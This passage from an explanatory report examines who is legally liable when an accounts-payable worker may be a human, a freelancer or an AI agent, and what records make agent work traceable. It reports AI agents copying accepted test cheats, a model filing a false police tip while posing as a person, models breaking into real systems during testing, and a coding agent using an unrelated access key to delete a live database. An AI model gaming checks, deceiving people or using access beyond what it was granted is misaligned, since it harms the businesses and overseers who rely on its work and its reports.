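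Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code that showed which code the system had accepted. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a teammate's accepted cheat. Some problems may have made whole teams more likely to cheat, which would exaggerate the difference, but Vaid also planted cheats in the record. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%.

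An investigator examining one agent from such a team would find that it had broken a clear rule and might replace it, but the replacement would read the same record. Vaid's results suggest that a fresh start helps only if the record is clean. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

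The but-for test also works poorly here. If the record contains three accepted cheats and one is enough to lead the next agent to cheat, removing any one of them changes little. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, each cheat has a degree of responsibility of about 1/3, because the other two would have to be removed before the outcome depended on it.

Removing the cheat wouldn't always have been enough either, because a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams without it, even though those teams had an empty team record to consult. The sentence was true and didn't permit cheating, so its author might never have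 suspected that it was the cause.

Cheats still influenced other agents after they were caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the system accepted the cheat, but much less well afterwards.

The agent still matters, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the exact rates may not carry over to accounts payable. But the same problem could arise in Dana's job. An agent that can read old supplier records will find many notes that say "Confirmed with supplier" and led to an approved payment, and it can't tell which followed a real call. Some of those notes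 may have come from people. Blaming Dana's agent would leave the notes in place, and the next agent could copy them.

### How long tracing can take

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the model as posing as a person. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published a report two days later.

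The police learned the tip's source 81 days after it arrived, and only because the developer told them. This should have been an easy case to trace, because Anthropic had built the model and was using it itself, with no staffing firm or freelancer in between. The model's form was one cause of the tip, and the assignment that sent the model to random live websites was another. Without that assignment there would have been no tip, so whoever designed it also has a degree of responsibility of 1.

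Another of Anthropic's investigations found a cause outside the models. Three models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April 2026, but it began reviewing the transcripts only on 23 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review followed a similar disclosure by OpenAI, and that Anthropic attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. The transcripts could show what the models did online, but explaining why they had internet access required knowing what the two companies had told each other.

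Dana's company may take just as long to discover the fraud. By then a clerk may have forgotten what happened that day, the freelancer may have rewritten the agent's instructions, and the provider may have replaced the model. The random calls to suppliers suggested in the previous section would therefore help most within a week or so of a change, while a clerk still remembered it or the investigator could rerun the agent.

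## Who is legally liable for a remote worker's mistake?

Tracing the error may take months or fail, and meanwhile the company is $48,000 short. Whom it can sue, and what it must prove, depends on whether Dana was an employee, an independent contractor or software. An employer has to pay for harm caused by its employees' careless work even if the employer did nothing wrong, but a business usually doesn't have to pay for harm caused by an independent contractor it hires. If Dana was software, the company generally has to show that somebody behind the software was careless, broke a contract or supplied a defective product.

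Most of the rules below are American common law, which judges develop case by case and which varies between states. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarises the rules on acting for others, and courts often follow it, although they don't have to. In it, an "agent" is a person who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control, not an AI agent.

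### The supplier's claim and the company's loss

The real supplier still hasn't received its money, so it can claim $48,000 from the company under their contract, whether Dana was a human or an AI. The company's best defence would be that the supplier made the fraud possible, for example by letting a criminal take over its email. In Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford (2018), a car dealer wired about $736,000 to a hacker who controlled the selling dealer's email account. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which dealer could more easily have prevented the fraud. If the fraudster who deceived Dana used a lookalike address instead of the supplier's own account, the company will probably have to pay twice.

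The fraudster owes the company the whole amount, but the company probably can't collect it. The table shows the company's main claims against everyone else, excluding any based on promises in its contract with the staffing firm.

| What Dana was | Who may owe the company money | What the company must prove |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk employed by the firm | The firm and the clerk | The clerk was careless while doing the job |
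| A freelancer | The freelancer, and sometimes the firm | The freelancer was careless; to reach the firm, also that it chose or supervised the freelancer badly, or was responsible for them on other grounds |
| An AI agent run by the firm | The firm | The firm was careless in setting up or supervising the agent |
| An AI agent run by a freelancer | The freelancer, and sometimes the firm | The freelancer was careless in using the agent; to reach the firm, the same as for any freelancer |

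### If Dana was the firm's employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The company would have to prove that Dana was negligent, was employed by the firm, and was acting within the scope of that employment. H2O's *Vicarious Liability*, part of an open legal casebook, explains that the employer's own hiring, training and supervision don't matter to this claim.

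American courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. A negligence claim may therefore fail, even though negligence seems easy to prove because a reasonable clerk would have phoned the supplier. The company would do better to claim negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that other people reasonably rely on, such as "Confirmed with supplier."

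The firm might dispute that it was Dana's employer. Under the Restatement, an employer controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work. The firm paid Dana, but the company's manager may have decided which invoices Dana handled and how. The firm could argue that the company had borrowed Dana and become the employer for this purpose. If a court agreed, Dana's carelessness would be that of the company's own employee, and the company's vicarious claim against the firm would fail.

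Skipping a required phone call was still within the scope of Dana's employment, because Dana was doing assigned work, though badly. Colluding with the fraudster would have been outside it, because an employee who pursues an independent scheme with no intention of serving the employer is acting outside the scope of employment. Geistfeld (2024) calls this the motive test and points out that it almost always prevents victims of sexual assault at work from recovering damages from the employer. The company could therefore recover from the firm if Dana was lazy, but perhaps not if Dana was colluding with the fraudster, unless the firm had been careless in hiring Dana.

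The clerk is also personally liable. According to H2O's *Tort Liability* (2024), people who act for others always remain liable for their own torts, the civil wrongs for which courts award compensation. But few clerks have $48,000, so the company would sue the firm.

The company is also vicariously responsible for its own employees, so if its manager was careless in approving the payment, that carelessness counts as the company's. Most states reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault. If a jury put 40% of the fault on the company, the company would recover $28,800. In many states it would recover nothing if its share were more than half, and in a few states any fault at all can defeat the claim.

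### If Dana was a freelancer

Independent contractors decide for themselves how to do a job, and the business that hires them is not usually liable for their negligence. The firm found Dana's freelancer through a platform and doesn't know how the freelancer works, which suggests the freelancer is a contractor. But calling someone a contractor in an agreement doesn't settle the question. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, stresses that courts look at the actual relationship and that a right to control someone's work counts even if rarely used. If the firm fixed the freelancer's hours and could dictate each step, a court might treat the freelancer as an employee.

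A 2024 European Union directive makes it easier for platform workers to show that they are employees. If a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise. According to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law, and by mid-October none had fully done so. The directive is about workers' rights, so a court might not apply the presumption to a customer's claim for a lost payment.

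If the freelancer really was a contractor, the company could still claim that the firm was itself negligent in choosing or supervising them. The company would have to identify something the firm should have done, such as checking a sample of phone records, and show that this would probably have prevented the loss. A firm that hired somebody with good ratings and received no complaints has a decent defence.

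The company may have a better claim under the Restatement's rule on subagents. An agent that delegates its duties to someone else remains responsible to the principal for that person's conduct. So if the staffing firm had agreed to process payments on the company's behalf and under the company's control, it would be responsible for the freelancer's conduct even if the freelancer was not its employee. The firm will say that it agreed only to supply a worker. The answer depends largely on their contract.

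### If Dana was an AI agent

A program cannot be an agent in the legal sense because an agent must be a person, a category that includes companies and governments but not software. DeMott explained in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006) that common law treats a program as the instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. American legislation on electronic transactions treats programs the same way, even though it uses the term "electronic agent".

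So the firm can't escape liability by blaming the program. An employer can sometimes avoid paying for harm an employee caused while on a "frolic", the traditional legal word for going off on business of one's own. DeMott argues that software can't go on a frolic, because even when it malfunctions unexpectedly, it is still its user's instrument.

But it also follows that the firm has no employee whose negligence it must pay for. To get damages for negligence, the company must show that a person or organisation was careless. For example, the firm may never have tested whether the agent wrote false notes, or may have let it enter "Confirmed with supplier" without a record of a call.

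Suppose a firm trained its staff well, tested its software properly and supervised both. The firm has to pay if a clerk skips a call and writes a false note, but it may owe nothing if its AI agent does the same, because nobody was careless. A careful business can therefore reduce its liability by replacing people with software, even if the software makes just as many mistakes.

If a freelancer runs an AI agent without telling anyone, the freelancer is the agent's user. The firm is responsible only in the ways it would be for any other freelancer.

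### What Air Canada's chatbot case settled

The most quoted decision on this subject is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. According to a page the chatbot linked to, they could not, and Air Canada refused the refund.

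The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss. Moffatt proved all five and won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but never explained why. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", words that are often wrongly attributed to the airline. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and so never had to decide whether software can be an agent.

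The decision doesn't make businesses automatically liable for their software either. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, but the airline had offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked or was tested. A staffing firm with thorough test records would be harder to hold liable.

Reliance would also be harder to prove in Dana's case. The tribunal saw no reason for a customer to double-check one part of a website against another. Dana's manager, however, was responsible for checking payments, and the firm would argue that no competent approver relies on an unsupported note about a new bank account.

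### Rulings from 2026

On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. The court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements". *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers themselves.

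Both rulings concern what software told the public in a company's name. Courts have said much less about AI agents that take actions. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* said the question of liability for harm to consumers "remains wide open".

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one of many possible test cases. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a problem with its login credentials. The agent found another access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Brinsa also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. His position indicates how a regulator may approach such cases, but it doesn't bind a court deciding who pays.

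### When a software vendor is the employer's agent

Mobley v. Workday tests whether a company that supplies software can be its customer's agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none of them. Many rejections came within minutes. He sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination.

US anti-discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's case against Workday to continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the company. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than simply applying the employers' criteria. According to Chang, Lin also observed that nothing in these laws distinguishes between delegating a task to an automated agent and delegating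 it to a human.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally let applicants over 40 bring their age claims together. Sellers reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) that in June 2026 the judge let claims under California law and a disability claim proceed, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to split up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

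A misdirected payment isn't discrimination, so the company couldn't use these laws against Dana's firm. The dispute over control is still relevant, because customers usually can't see how software like Workday's reaches its results. Chang argues that employers nevertheless keep enough control to make Workday their agent, because they can switch features off, audit results, override recommendations and end the contract.

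That test may be too broad. Almost any customer can end a contract or ignore a supplier's advice, and this doesn't normally make the supplier an agent. Chang tries to limit the theory to vendors whose software substantially influences a decision, which would exclude a plain database. Even a vendor that qualifies as an agent is not necessarily an employee. Some courts require much more control before they hold a principal liable for an agent's negligence, although Chang thinks the difference is smaller than it seems.

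### Laws against blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law began as a bill called AB 316.

California's ban on arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously changes less than it may seem to. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), reports that legislative staff knew of no defendant who had ever won with this argument, and notes that claimants still have to prove every element of their case. Industry groups objected that the wording might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final law expressly allows evidence on all three.

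The staffing firm therefore couldn't defend itself in California by saying that its AI agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that the fraud was unforeseeable, that the manager should have caught it, or, if plausible, that Dana was an independent freelancer. Because the law rules out the autonomy defense only for AI, a firm that doesn't know whether Dana was a person or a program has a reason to prefer the explanation that Dana was a person.

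Connecticut has a narrower rule. Since October 2026, employers there have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### Why European product law won't return the money

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if nobody proves they were careless. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to software, including AI systems. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

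The directive also helps claimants prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

None of this helps Dana's company. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, only natural persons (human beings, not companies) have a right to compensation. That right covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for professional purposes. Even a self-employed supplier who lost $48,000 this way would have no claim under the directive. The directive would be relevant if a defective AI agent injured somebody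 or destroyed their family photographs.

A company in Dana's position would have to rely on its contract with the software's developer, if it had one. In the chain described earlier, only the freelancer had such a contract, in return for $5 of usage.

### When nobody can establish what Dana was

In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40% chance that Dana was the firm's employee, a 35% chance that she was a freelancer and a 25% chance that she was an AI agent. The claimant can plead all three possibilities, but none is above 50%. A vicarious liability claim that requires Dana to be an employee would therefore fail, even if everybody agrees that someone or something working under the firm's contract wrote a false note.

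The firm's silence could change those odds. When a party fails to produce relevant evidence without a good explanation, a court may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada didn't say what its bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted the passenger's figure of about $380 each way. If the staffing firm billed for Dana's hours but wouldn't produce payroll records or a freelancer's contract, a court might draw a similar inference. The inference is weaker against a firm that never knew who did the work.

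The American case Ybarra v. Spangard (1944) goes further. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. California's Supreme Court required them to explain their conduct, because the patient had been unconscious and in their care. Dana's company also couldn't see what happened behind the account. But unlike the patient, it could have protected itself by demanding better records when it signed the contract, so a court may well refuse to extend the rule that far.

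The company might also rely on what the firm led it to believe. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, someone who only seemed to act for a business can bind it if the business itself created that impression and the other side reasonably believed it. DeMott describes the typical dispute as involving "a careless principal and a credulous third party, linked by a devious agent".

A company email address is not enough to create the impression that someone can make contracts for the company. In CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express (2006), a man bought old railway cars by email and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. He had a Recovery Express email address and shared the company's office, but he held no position there. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that otherwise even a night watchman with a company email address could sign the same contracts as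 the president.

If a staffing firm sends a customer "Dana, accounts-payable clerk" and bills for Dana's hours, the customer's manager could reasonably think that Dana was reporting on the firm's behalf. An email address alone would be much weaker evidence of that. This argument applies whether Dana was an employee or a freelancer. It is less certain if Dana was a program, because the usual rule makes a principal liable for a tort that its apparent agent committed, and a program can't commit a tort. The customer would have to persuade the court that the false note was the firm's own statement, as the chatbot's answer was Air Canada's.

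The company's safest claims are those that would succeed whatever Dana was. It could argue that the firm promised somebody would call suppliers and nobody did, or that no careful firm would supply a worker to handle bank details without checking who or what was doing the job.

### Can the company discipline the manager or make them pay?

In almost every US state, employment is "at will" unless a contract or union agreement provides otherwise. The company wouldn't have to prove carelessness to dismiss the manager for approving the payment, as long as its real reason wasn't an unlawful one such as discrimination.

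Many other countries require employers to have a good reason for dismissing someone. In Britain, tribunals apply a test from British Home Stores v Burchell (1978) to dismissals for misconduct. The employer must honestly believe that the employee was guilty, have reasonable grounds for that belief, and have carried out a reasonable investigation. It doesn't have to prove that the misconduct happened. Dismissal must also be a reasonable response, so one honest mistake in a long career may not justify it.

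A reasonable investigation of the Dana payment would establish whether the company required a phone call for every new account, whether the manager knew about that rule, and whether the workload left time to insist on the call. Because employees have a duty to follow lawful instructions, a manager who ignored a clear rule is in a much weaker position than one who was told to "review" notes like Dana's.

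The company couldn't fairly discipline the manager for breaking a rule to check AI output with special care if nobody had said that Dana was, or might be, an AI agent. A rule that covers every change of bank details avoids this problem. A clerk who secretly used a chatbot did know that AI was involved, and the clerk's employer could treat the secrecy itself as misconduct if its rules required disclosure.

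Making the manager repay the $48,000 is harder, although the traditional common-law rule allows an employer to recover its losses from a careless employee. In Lister v Romford Ice (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The employer's insurers compensated the father and then sought reimbursement from the son, which Britain's highest court approved. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

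Other places restrict these claims by law. California requires employers to reimburse employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs, which makes it hard to charge an employee for an honest mistake. Under German labour court rules, an employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually all of it for gross negligence or intentional harm. Courts can reduce the amount when it is out of proportion to the employee's pay.

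Under the German approach, the company would have to prove that the manager broke a duty, how serious the breach was and that it caused the loss. A manager who trusted a plausible note might owe a modest share of the loss, while one who approved the payment after a warning from the bank might owe most of it. Limiting what employees pay makes sense because the company profits from fast approvals and can insure against the occasional bad one, while the manager earns the same salary however large the payments are.

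The staffing firm would face similar limits if it tried to recover money from an employed clerk. If Dana was an AI agent, the firm could seek money only from the agent's developer, whose terms of service probably limit any claim.

### Should a business answer for its software as it does for its staff?

Some scholars want to extend vicarious liability to AI agents, so that a firm would pay for their errors as it does for a clerk's. In the essay that Heaton discusses, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that a company would be liable for mistakes made by people it hired to write its summaries, so it should also be liable if it uses faulty AI for the same job. The rule would remove the advantage that careful firms now get by replacing employees with software.

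Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to applying agency law directly to software, which doesn't respond to incentives and penalties as people do. They would use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, partly by technical means such as limits on what other systems allow an AI agent to do. Kolt (2026), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make decisions very quickly and in ways people can't interpret.

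These objections are weaker against making an agent's operator pay, because a firm that expects to pay for false notes has a reason to install the controls that Desai and Riedl recommend.

A harder problem is that employers are vicariously liable only when an employee has done something wrong, and current law has no standard for deciding whether a program has. One solution is to ask whether the same conduct would have been negligent in a person. The law professor Ryan Abbott has proposed a version of this test, and Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue more generally that the law should judge AI by objective standards because it has no intentions. Under this test, if an AI wrote "Confirmed with supplier" without confirming anything, its operator would have to pay, because a person who did the same would have been careless.

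This standard may be unfair to software that makes fewer but stranger mistakes. Suppose clerks get 1,000 of 100,000 entries wrong and an AI agent gets 100 wrong, but some of the agent's errors are ones no clerk would make. A court that looked at one of those errors would call it careless, even though the agent makes a tenth as many errors as the clerks. However, employers already pay for the isolated lapses of excellent employees, and a firm that switched to the agent would have far fewer lapses to pay for.

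If vicarious liability and a reasonable-person standard both applied, the company could recover damages from the firm without knowing whether Dana was the firm's employee or its AI agent. The company would still need to know whether Dana was a freelancer, because the firm might not be responsible for a freelancer's mistakes.

### Strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent

Under strict liability, a business that uses an AI agent would pay for the harm it causes even if neither the business nor the agent fell below any standard of care. Suppose one request in 1,000 is fraudulent. The $12 phone call from the earlier example catches 80% of frauds, so it prevents an average loss of $38.40 per request. A firm that skips the call is therefore careless, at least under the economic test that some American courts use, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is likely to prevent.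 If the firm makes the calls, the remaining frauds cost an average of 0.001 × 0.2 × $48,000 = $9.60 per request. The customer bears that loss under a negligence rule, but the firm bears it under strict liability, which gives the firm a reason to look for further precautions that courts would not think to require.

Strict liability might make customers less careful, since somebody else would always pay, but courts could reduce damages when customers are partly at fault. A stronger objection is that strict liability would make AI more expensive to use even where it is safer than a freelancer, whose mistakes the firm usually doesn't have to pay for.

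A rule that applied only to AI would also require proof that Dana was an AI. It would give the firm a new reason to hide its AI agents, and it would give freelancers who use chatbots a new reason to claim they wrote everything themselves. Strict liability could work without that proof only if it also applied to human workers.

### Suing the AI itself

The most radical proposal is to make AI agents legal persons, as companies are, so that people could sue them directly. An agent would need money or insurance to pay claims. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue for giving advanced AI systems legal rights. Leibo and colleagues' scheme for seizing an agent's funds, described earlier, has a similar purpose.

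The danger is that a business could give a risky job to an agent with few assets. If Dana were a legal person with $5,000 and no insurance, the company would lose $43,000 unless it could also sue the firm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that those who profit from AI might avoid liability for what they created. Compulsory insurance would reduce the risk, but somebody would have to set the premium and check that each agent was insured.

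Of these proposals, legal personality would help least with an account like Dana's. The company would have to show that Dana was an AI agent and identify which one, since another copy of the same model might have its own funds and insurer.

Lawmakers could make a staffing firm liable for careless work under any account it supplies, whoever or whatever did the work, so that liability wouldn't depend on what Dana was. The firm would lose the protection it now has when it hires independent freelancers, and would probably raise its prices or refuse to use people it couldn't supervise. A customer can already negotiate much the same liability terms in its contract with the firm, but an outsider harmed by Dana's work has no such contract, so only a change in the law would help them.

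## What should AI agents disclose and record so that their work can be traced?

If the company sued over the lost $48,000, lawyers would argue about whether Dana was more likely an employee, a freelancer or a program, because nobody had kept a record that showed which. Traceability means that people can follow a piece of work back to who or what did each step, and on whose authority. It requires someone to start keeping records before anything goes wrong.

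Most proposals for AI agents involve seven kinds of record. The table shows what the company might have learned from each after the fraud, supposing Dana was an AI agent run by a freelancer hired by the staffing firm.

| Record | Question it answers | What the company might have learned |
|---|---|---|
| A label saying that it is an AI | Is a program doing this? | A program wrote "Confirmed with supplier" |
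| An identifier for the agent and its version | Which program, and where else does it work? | Eight other accounts run the same version |
| A login of its own | Did the agent or its user take this step? | The change came through the agent's login, not the freelancer's |
| A signed record of delegation | Who allowed it? | The firm authorised the freelancer, but nobody authorised the agent |
| A log that nobody can quietly alter | What happened, and in what order? | The agent read the email, made no call and wrote the note |
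| A named human owner | Who has to answer for it? | The freelancer's name and phone number |
| Notice of changes | Does the old track record still apply? | A new model took over three weeks before the fraud |

There is little evidence yet about how well these records work. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that identity systems for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

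### Saying that it is an AI

Labelling agents' accounts is easy, but it depends on operators being honest. Suppose agents run 30 of a company's 100 accounts and their operators label 21 of them. Agents still run 9 of the 79 unlabelled accounts, so the chance that an unlabelled account is an agent's falls from 30% to about 11%. A manager may worry less about these accounts, although they include every agent whose operator chose to hide it. Operators have a motive to hide their agents, since Schilke and Reimann found that people trust workers less when those workers disclose AI use.

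Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, unless this is obvious. It isn't obvious if the agent has a human name and makes deliberate typing mistakes. But a freelancer who gives somebody else's agent a human name may not count as a provider, in which case the duty doesn't apply to them. The duty also doesn't cover a clerk who sends a manager text written by a chatbot, because the manager is dealing directly with the clerk.

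*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation of the agent disclosing by default that it is an AI. Some of the 21 may do so anyway, because the researchers relied on public information and emails with developers and did not test the agents' behaviour. Companies that sell agents to businesses generally leave disclosure to the customer. In Dana's chain of contracts, the decision would fall to the freelancer, who earns more by not disclosing.

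Labels are also too coarse for work done partly by a person and partly by AI. If a clerk phones the supplier and then has a chatbot tidy up the note, "AI-assisted" is accurate but makes the note look less reliable than it is. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching identifiers to selected outputs, such as purchases, and a company could do something similar for important statements. For example, it could replace the free-text note on its form with three fields: who spoke to the supplier, on what number, and when. A person or program that hadn't called would have to leave the fields blank or invent details that phone records could contradict.

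### An identifier for each agent and version

The company can know that Dana is an AI without knowing which other accounts would fall for the same email. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People who deal with the system could use the ID to look up information about it. They compare this with aviation, where an ID identifies a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. They think IDs are most justified where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people.

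Dana would need several identifiers, because a fault can arise in a conversation, in the instructions or in the model. A manager could use a session ID to find the conversation in which Dana read the fraudster's email, and an ID for the instructions to find every account that the freelancer had told to "fill in the confirmation note". The manager could use the model version to find accounts that may share a flaw in the model, and then pool the results of checks on them.

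The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) points out that conventional identity systems assume long-lived human accounts, while agents may exist only briefly, update themselves and act for many users at once. The coalition, an industry group, proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity backed by claims that others can verify. A thief could do less with a short-lived identity, but unless someone records which identities belonged to the same agent, Dana's history would disappear each time one expired.

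*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal agent IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. An operator with a bad record could also register the same agent under a new ID, unless registration requires a verified name or costs enough to discourage this.

Programs usually identify themselves to websites with a user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request, but any program can send any text. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents published stable strings and network addresses that websites could check. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, as a human visitor would. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets websites verify where they came from using OpenAI's published key. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures,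 study finds* quotes Staufer as saying that website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and content-scraping bots apart.

Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, says AI assistants work just like human assistants, so they may ignore the files that tell bots which pages to avoid. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's comparison is reasonable when it comes to access, but it doesn't justify hiding that a visitor is an agent. A human assistant who phones a shop can say whom they are calling for, and can get into trouble for lying about it.

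### A login of its own

Many agents use a person's login, so the logs can't show whether the person or the agent took a particular action. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, compares this to giving another person your password. The foundation's members report seeing this problem at private equity firms, whose AI assistants had access to email and document systems.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to whoever operates them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts.

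If the freelancer and the agent had separate logins, the company could see which login was used to change the supplier's bank details. This would be good evidence of who made the change, but not proof. The freelancer could make a careless change through the agent's login and blame the software, or let the agent use the freelancer's login and hide the agent's involvement. Many credentials also work for anybody who gets hold of them, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

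NIST's current project wouldn't do much for Dana's company. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limits the project's initial scope to agents inside businesses that can see and control them. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources, which would include an undisclosed agent two contracts away, for possible later work. NIST continued its series on the subject in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

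### Following one delegation from a person to a tool

A login shows who or what entered a system, but not who gave permission. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes impersonation, in which an agent acts as if it were the user, from delegation, in which the agent's access token names both the user and the agent. An access token is a small digital file that a program presents to gain access.

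South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, explain how to build delegation on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that already let people sign in to one service with an account from another. Suppose the staffing firm ran Dana openly as an agent, supervised by an employee called Maya. Their scheme could work like this:

1. Maya logs in to an identity provider, a service that checks who people are. It gives her a signed ID token.
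2. Maya registers Dana with the same provider. Dana's agent-ID token contains a unique identifier and can also list the model version and known limitations.
3. Maya signs a delegation token. It includes a hash of each of the other two tokens, which is a short code that changes if the contents change, so nobody can attach the delegation to a different person or agent. It allows Dana to read invoices and enter new bank details as "pending" until 6 p.m., and it says where to check whether Maya has withdrawn permission.
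4. Dana asks the supplier database to change the bank details and presents the tokens. The database checks the signatures, the expiry time and whether the delegation covers the request.
5. The database saves the new details as pending and records that Dana entered them on Maya's authority.

If the fraudster's email persuaded Dana to try to activate the new account, the database would reject the request because of the limits in the delegation token. The signatures show who set those limits, but if Maya had let Dana activate new accounts, every signature would be valid and the fraud would go through.

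Useful limits can be hard to write. South and colleagues distinguish between limiting the resources an agent can use and limiting the tasks it can do. Ordinary software can easily enforce a rule about which database an agent may edit, but an agent may loosely interpret a task such as "confirm with the supplier." The company could enforce this step by having the database reject new bank details that lack the reference number of a recorded call.

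If Dana asked a second agent to help, an ordinary OAuth token couldn't link that agent's actions back to Dana, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Each further delegation would need its own record. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to record delegations clearly and not to let users give agents more authority than the users themselves have.

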